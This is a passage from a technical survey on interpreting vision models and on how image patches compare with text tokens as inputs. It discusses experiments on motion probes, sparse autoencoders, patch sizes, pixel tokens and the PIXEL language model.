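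The team also removed attention between nearby tokens in the layers around this transition. V-JEPA 2 turned the 16 frames of each clip into 8 time steps of 196 tokens. In the table, an *R*² of 1 means that the probe predicts direction perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always giving the average. The third column shows how often a probe could tell physically possible clips from impossible ones, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

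| Attention removed | Direction (*R*²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both: 3 patches, 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Both: 13 patches, 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

In the fourth row, direction is almost lost while still-image classification barely changes. This is the clearest separation of motion from appearance in these studies. But a still image contains no change over time, so the model may not need attention between time steps to classify it. A stricter control would use the moving clips and ask for something visible in one frame, such as the ball's colour.

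Joseph, Garrido and colleagues also tried to change the direction of motion that their probes read from the hidden states. Editing the hidden states along one probe's direction left an error of more than 80 degrees, while editing along all of the dozens they had found reduced it to less than half a degree. They contrast this with language models, where a single direction can control a behaviour such as refusing a request. The comparison is uneven because the language-model experiments changed what the model wrote, whereas this one changed only what the probes read, and the probes read from the same directions that the team had edited.

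Probes for motion can also succeed for the wrong reason. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports these accuracies for linear probes on four encoders:

| Encoder | Forwards or backwards | Speed | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (images) | 65.3% | 73.5% | 97.4% |
| ViCLIP (video) | 56.9% | 70.3% | 97.5% |
| VideoMAE (video) | 65.1% | 76.8% | 95.7% |
| V-JEPA (video) | 80.8% | 81.2% | 98.8% |

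SigLIP is an image encoder, yet it does almost as well as V-JEPA on direction of movement. The object's position at the first time step is enough to determine the answer, so this column doesn't show whether a model represents motion. The first column is a better test because a clip and its reversal contain the same frames. V-JEPA is clearly ahead on that test, while VideoMAE does no better than SigLIP.

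Joseph, Garrido and colleagues varied the ball's starting point, which should prevent this shortcut. At the highest speed, however, the ball travels about 4.4 metres from a starting area 4 metres wide, so its average position is still partly correlated with its direction. Position alone is unlikely to explain why direction becomes readable so suddenly, because position should be available in earlier layers too.

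### Sparse features that flicker

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on DINOv2, which processed 16 frames separately, and on VideoMAE, which uses tubelets. Each SAE kept the 64 strongest of 6,144 features per token. For DINOv2, the correlation between activations at the same grid position in consecutive frames was 0.435 for the original hidden states and 0.277 for the SAE features.

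They attribute the drop to the cutoff at 64. A feature that ranks 64th in one frame and 65th in the next goes from active to zero, even if the hidden state has hardly changed. A researcher following a "hand" feature through a clip might see it vanish and return while the hand stays in view.

An added loss that rewards similar features at the same position in consecutive frames reduces the flicker. Combining this loss with a dictionary divided into two groups raised the correlation to 0.462 but lowered the variance explained from 45 to 28 per cent. The correlation is now higher than in the original hidden states, so the SAE may also be smoothing out real changes, such as the change in features that should occur at an object's old position when it moves away.

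These SAEs don't separate motion from appearance. DINOv2's features describe single frames by design. VideoMAE's features could describe movement, but Dokme and Vishwanath didn't test this while holding appearance constant. A linear classifier recognised actions better from VideoMAE's hidden states (29.2 per cent) than from DINOv2's (17.4 per cent), but VideoMAE was pretrained on the same video collection.

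They also found that a common score for how consistent a feature's meaning is can't be compared across models, because it relies on each model's own measure of similarity. The score is higher when the clips that activate a feature most are more similar. VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 about 0.37, but both scored about 0.68 when CLIP was used to measure similarity. CLIP was trained on still images, so even this agreement is weak evidence about features for motion.

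### Long videos and long texts

Text also has an order, but no sampling rate. "Ten years later" takes three words, and a description of one second can fill a page. In a video with evenly spaced frames, consecutive time steps are a fixed interval apart, and the user can change that interval. If the user keeps only every other frame, the ball from the earlier example moves 8 pixels per frame instead of 4. A probe trained to read speed in pixels per frame would then give a different speed for the same event.

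Neighbouring frames are also much more redundant than neighbouring words. The model in *Map the Flow* can answer questions about a ten-second clip from one frame in thirty, whereas keeping one word in thirty would leave almost nothing of a text. As with neighbouring patches, removing a single frame may therefore have little effect even if the model relies on what that frame shows. Similarly, 16 frames from one clip are far from 16 independent examples.

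V-JEPA 2's encoder has no causal attention mask, so tokens from the first time step can attend to tokens from the last. If a probe on those first tokens predicts that a ball will fall off a table, the tokens may already contain information from later frames that show the fall.

Dokme and Vishwanath adapted their added loss from language-model SAEs that encourage adjacent tokens to share features. Adjacent tokens in a text usually belong to the same passage, but the same grid position in the next frame may show something else if the camera has moved. With DINOv2, the loss raised accuracy over a standard SAE by 2.2 points on Kinetics-400, which has more camera movement (from 28.3 to 30.5 per cent), and by only 1.1 points on the collection filmed mostly with a fixed camera. These figures don't support their suggestion that the loss helped less on Kinetics-400 because of camera movement.

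## How much of the difference comes from tokenisation itself?

Most of the comparisons so far are between a vision transformer and a language model, which differ in their tokens, attention mask, training objective and data all at once. Training alone can make a large difference. ViT-S/16 and DeiT-S/16 cut a photograph into the same 196 patches, but decoding those patches usually gives opposite maps. To find out what the tokens contribute, researchers have to change only the tokens. The experiments closest to this mostly measure accuracy, and only some examine the model's internals.

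### One model at several patch sizes

In *FlexiViT*, Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) trained a vision transformer to work with many patch sizes. At each training step they randomly picked a patch size between 8 and 48 pixels, cut 240 × 240 images into patches of that size, and resized the projection matrix and position vectors to fit. All patch sizes share the other weights. The model processes 25 patch tokens (5 × 5) with 48-pixel patches and 900 (30 × 30) with 8-pixel patches. An ordinary ViT quickly loses accuracy at patch sizes other than the one it trained with.

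This design keeps the data, objective, mask and nearly all the weights fixed, but the number of tokens and the amount of computation still change with the patch size.

Beyer and colleagues used Chefer and colleagues' relevance propagation to map which areas of an image were relevant to the model's decisions. Smaller patches spread the relevance over more and smaller areas. In a photograph with a coffee, a knife and a fork, the model marked different areas as most relevant to "fork" with 48-pixel patches than with 8-pixel ones. The maps also changed for other photographs in which the model predicted the same class at every patch size, so different predictions can't fully explain the changes. Beyer and colleagues present these maps only as examples and don't measure how much they differ.

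Part of the change comes from the coarser grid. One 48-pixel patch covers the same area as 36 patches of 8 pixels, so the coarse map cannot show two separate spots within that patch. Averaging the fine map over blocks of 6 × 6 patches would remove this effect. If the maps still differed, the model would be relying on different parts of the picture at different patch sizes.

Beyer and colleagues also compared hidden states across patch sizes, using a measure of how similarly two sets of hidden states arrange the same images. The patch representations were similar from the first layer to the middle of the network, diverged at the MLP of the sixth block, and converged again in the last block. The class token stayed similar throughout. Some of the agreement at the end comes from training the model to reproduce one teacher's predictions at every patch size. The divergence is more informative,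 because it shows that changing the patch size changes the hidden states in the second half of the network even when the weights are the same. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on those layers at one patch size might therefore fail at another.

A token from the centre of the image most resembled the tokens that covered the same place at other patch sizes. This may be because content stays in place, or because the tokens share position information. The model resizes all its position vectors from a single 7 × 7 grid, so tokens at the same place share position information whatever the picture shows. Comparing tokens from two different photographs would show how much of the similarity is due to position.

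Patch size also affects how strongly the model favours shape over texture. Beyer and colleagues tested FlexiViT on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. With larger patches, a greater share of its correct answers matched the shape, mainly because it recognised textures less often. Ordinary ViTs trained with 16- and 30-pixel patches showed much the same preference as FlexiViT at those sizes.

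### Down to single pixels

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, trained separate models with patches from 16 × 16 pixels down to a single pixel. The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet in per cent:

| Model | Image | 16 px | 8 px | 4 px | 2 px | 1 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | 64 × 64 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| DeiT-Base | 128 × 128 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 82.9 | – |
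| Adventurer-Base | 224 × 224 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.6 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that, with one token per pixel, one pass through ImageNet at 224 × 224 would take DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, 968 hours on a single A100 GPU, compared with 0.36 hours with 16-pixel patches. Their longest sequences therefore come from Adventurer-Base, which replaces attention with Mamba, a method whose compute grows linearly with sequence length. That model has no attention maps, and the results for every model are task scores.

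Smaller patches bring both more tokens and finer detail. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues kept the 16-pixel patches of a 128 × 128 image and interpolated between the token vectors to lengthen the sequence from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose only from 78.1 to 78.2 per cent. Patches of 4 pixels, which also give 1,024 tokens, raised accuracy to 82.3 per cent. Sequence length alone therefore does not explain the gain.

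The experiment by Wang and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that large patches lose visual information. DeiT-Base's vectors have as many components as a 16 × 16 patch has colour values, so the projection could keep all of them. Small patches may instead help because they let attention compare parts of the picture that would otherwise share one token. A probe can't recover detail from a token if the projection has discarded it, but it might find retained detail that the model makes little use of.

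Smaller patches improved Adventurer-Base's scores on two tasks that require the model to locate objects. In segmentation on ADE20K, with only a linear layer on top, it scored 44.0 with 16-pixel patches and 46.8 with 2-pixel patches. In object detection on COCO, its score rose from 48.4 with 16-pixel patches to 50.3 with 4-pixel patches. Some of the gain in segmentation comes from the fact that small squares follow an outline better than large ones.

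Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, did examine attention. They shrank ImageNet photographs to 28 × 28 pixels and trained one ViT on 784 single pixels and another on 196 patches of 2 × 2. The pixel model was slightly more accurate, at 76.1 per cent compared with 75.7. For each head, they measured two things:

- The attention distance is the average distance from a token to the tokens it draws on, weighted by attention.
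- The attention offset is the distance from the token to the centre of its attention.

If a token draws equally on one token 10 pixels to its left and another 10 pixels to its right, the distance is 10 and the offset is 0.

The attention distances of the two models followed a similar pattern in the last layers, but the pixel model attended more locally in the early layers. A likely reason is that it has to use attention to combine neighbouring pixels, whereas the other model's projection has already combined them in groups of four. If so, the pixel model's early layers do a similar job to those of a language model, which assemble words from subwords. But going from four pixels per token to one is a small change, and the result may not extend to patches of 256 pixels.

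Nguyen and colleagues also report that the pixel model's first layer attends to small areas far from the attending pixel. They infer that the areas are small from a low attention distance, but this inference fails for any single head, because a head's attention distance cannot be less than its offset. The low distances and the high offsets must therefore belong to different heads.

When each token is a single pixel, a model can also use a lookup table, as language models do. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of the 256 possible values in each colour channel its own learned vector, and joined three vectors to represent a pixel. Switching from projection to lookup raised accuracy from 76.1 to 76.6 per cent, with the tokens still standing for the same pixels. The choice between the two seems to matter little for accuracy, though this experiment didn't compare the hidden states.

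Another experiment kept 256 pixels (16 × 16) in each token but changed which pixels were grouped together. Pairs of pixels were swapped before each 224 × 224 image was cut up, using the same swaps for every image. Accuracy fell from 82.8 per cent with no swaps to 80.5 per cent with 10,000 swaps and 57.6 per cent with 25,000, which moved nearly every pixel. Removing the position vectors altogether lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

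So it can matter greatly which pixels share a token. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the swaps also give each token a different arrangement of pixels, while the projection matrix relies on the arrangement being the same in every patch. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of losing neighbouring pixels. Nobody could draw an ordinary heat map for the scrambled model, since each of its tokens stands for pixels scattered over the whole picture.

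### Tokens that follow outlines

If the grid is a poor way to divide a picture, tokens that follow the outlines in it might work better. Nguyen and colleagues tried two older segmentation algorithms. FH joins neighbouring pixels that look alike, while SLIC starts from a grid and adjusts the boundaries in rounds:

| Tokens | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 × 16 patches | 82.7% |
| SLIC, one round | 82.4% |
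| SLIC, two rounds | 78.9% |
| FH | 81.3% |

After one round, SLIC's segments are still almost the original grid, so only the second round really tests irregular segments, and it made the model worse. FH also did worse than patches, even though its model trained for longer and could use up to 225 tokens instead of 196. The problem may lie in turning segments into vectors, because an irregular segment has no fixed arrangement of pixels for a projection matrix to act on. These results therefore don't show that outlines are unhelpful, and they, too, measure only accuracy.

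Kalibhat and colleagues used whole objects as tokens. One pretrained model found the objects in a picture and produced a vector for each. Another identified relations between the objects, such as "beside", which CLIP's text encoder turned into further tokens. A transformer then learned to match these sets of tokens with captions. It was 47 per cent better than a ViT at finding the right image for a caption.

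Little of this improvement can safely be credited to the tokens. The ViT was trained from scratch on COCO, a fairly small dataset, whereas the object tokens came from models that had already been trained extensively. A fine-tuned CLIP encoder, which also had extensive training, is a fairer comparison, and the advantage over it was 9 per cent. The method also includes extra attention between related objects, which the comparison models lack.

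An attention map over such tokens would be easier to read, because a weight on the dog's token has a clear meaning. But the segmentation model computes that token in the context of the whole image, so it may also carry information about the beach.

### Tokens without a place in the picture

Image tokenisers usually tie each code to one block of the image. *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?* (Schenkel, Schürmann and Taş, 2026) compares this design with one whose tokens have no assigned place. Both tokenisers cut a 256 × 256 image into 256 patches, use the same encoder and decoder design and a codebook of 16,384 entries, and learn to rebuild the image. In the first, the encoder's output at each patch becomes a code. The second adds 256 learned vectors to the sequence and passes only these to the decoder. Schenkel and colleagues call these vectors registers, but unlike the registers in DINOv2,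 they must carry all of the image's content.

To see what a token controls, they replaced it with a random entry from the codebook and measured which pixels of the rebuilt image changed. With *q*ⱼ for the share of the total change that falls in patch *j*, the spread of the effect is

*H* = −Σⱼ *q*ⱼ ln *q*ⱼ

A token that changes four patches equally has an *H* of ln 4 = 1.39. If it changes all 256 equally, *H* reaches its maximum of 5.55.

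Most patch tokens affected a small area of the picture. Many register tokens did too, although they weren't assigned to any part of it, and their effects were more spread out overall. A token can therefore become local without being cut from one part of the picture. However, the register design still has an encoder that reads patches and a decoder that fills in a grid of patches, which may make different registers more likely to affect different parts of the picture.

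Schenkel and colleagues then trained both tokenisers with an added loss that aligns the decoder's features with DINOv2's. The patch-based tokens stayed mostly local, but the effects of many register tokens spread over larger areas. The objective's effect on locality thus depends on the kind of token.

Some of the spread in *H* is misleading, because a number of register tokens hardly affect the image. Schenkel and colleagues attribute a peak at the highest values of *H* to these inactive tokens, so a high *H* is not evidence that a token summarises the picture. The two designs also differ in computation, because the register encoder processes 512 tokens instead of 256.

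### The same text as subwords and as pixels

A model can take the same sentence as input in subwords or as a picture of the words, so text allows a comparison that photographs do not. PIXEL, a language model built like a vision transformer, renders text on a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 wide and cuts it into 529 square patches. It learns by reconstructing hidden stretches of the strip.

Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pixology*, compared PIXEL with two models that each share part of its design. BERT learned from comparable text and also has bidirectional attention, but it reads subwords and predicts hidden subwords. MAE has PIXEL's architecture and also reconstructs hidden patches, but it learned from photographs. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on each task. Dependency parsing means working out which word in a sentence depends on which, and GLUE is a collection of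 tests of language understanding:

| Test | BERT | PIXEL | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Dependency parsing | 91% | 89% | 68% |
| GLUE | 80% | 74% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | – | 52% | 83% |

PIXEL is much closer to BERT than to MAE on language, but on photographs it is closer to a model that started from random weights, which scored 42 per cent. The model's strengths evidently depend more on its training data than on the patches. This is hardly surprising, since each test resembles one model's training data, but the results do show that a transformer can learn a good deal of grammar from patches.

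The tokens may have a clearer effect on where in the network information becomes readable. Tatariya and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens after each layer and trained probes on the result. One probe predicted which of 1,000 words occurred in a sentence. BERT did best in its early layers, since each subword starts from its own row in a table, while PIXEL improved steeply up to layer 7. PIXEL also peaked later than BERT on sentence structure, at layer 9. In its first layers, PIXEL did about as well as MAE on most tasks.

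The delay probably arises because PIXEL has to learn that several different sets of patches show the same word. The patches for "cool" depend on where the word starts on the strip, just as the dog touches different patches when it moves by 8 pixels. But BERT predicts subwords and PIXEL predicts pixels, and this comparison can't rule out that the difference in objective causes part of the delay.

A cleaner test uses three small versions of PIXEL that differ mainly in how the text is drawn. The standard version draws it without regard to patch boundaries. The "words" version adds space so that no patch contains parts of two words. The "bigrams" version does the same and also limits each patch to two characters.

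In the probes, the small "words" model did about as well as the larger standard PIXEL, and its ability to identify words peaked at layer 4 instead of layer 7. The small standard model showed no more knowledge of language than MAE. Moving the patch boundaries can therefore have a very large effect.

Word boundaries don't fully explain the difference, however, because the small "bigrams" model also follows them and did as badly as the standard one. Tatariya and colleagues suspect that the extra blank space in its input hides the boundaries and makes the sequences longer. The effect also depends on later training. The larger "bigrams" model did worse than standard PIXEL in the probes at first, but better once both had been fine-tuned on language tasks.

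Tokens that followed outlines brought no such benefit in Nguyen and colleagues' tests on photographs. One difference from text is that spaces mark word boundaries exactly, whereas FH and SLIC can only estimate object boundaries from colour.

### One vocabulary for both

A model with a single vocabulary for images and text would allow an even closer comparison. Apertus 1.5 was such a model in the first stage of its multimodal training, when it learned to predict both subwords and image codes. At that stage, researchers could apply the logit lens at image and text positions while keeping the architecture and type of objective the same. The released models output only text, so they don't allow this comparison.

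Even then, the comparison would not isolate tokenisation. Photographs and sentences have different content, and their vocabularies serve different purposes.

### Which modality is the special case?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether vision is an extension of language or language is a special case of something broader. Those who see vision as an extension argue that the main task is to show that analysing a network's mechanisms is useful in at least one setting. They consider studying other kinds of input a sensible way to spread risk, but not crucial, because they see little reason to expect methods that solve the problem for text to fail on images.

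The opposing view is that language makes interpretation look easier than it is. Words already divide the world into concepts that people share, so a feature in a text model has a good chance of matching one of them. Perception can be divided in many other ways, and a model trained only on images, such as DINO, may rely on distinctions that no language has a word for. Methods that work on such a model would be more general.

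Image models also have practical advantages for interpretability research, because they can be small for what they achieve and their ideal output is sometimes known exactly. For example, a network that compresses and rebuilds a picture should return the same picture, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word of a sentence. Learning to describe image features that have no names yet might also help with language models, which may contain concepts that people have never named.

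Patches are the more general kind of input token. PIXEL shows that a model can process any text as patches, and looking up a text token in an embedding table is a projection restricted to a short list of inputs. But the argument about unnamed concepts is mainly about training. CLIP and DINO both take patches as input, and only CLIP was trained on captions. We could compare them at the same patch size, using sparse autoencoders that reconstruct both models' activations equally well. If training on language makes features easy to name, CLIP's features should be easier to name than DINO's. If the patches are the obstacle, the two should be about equally hard to name.
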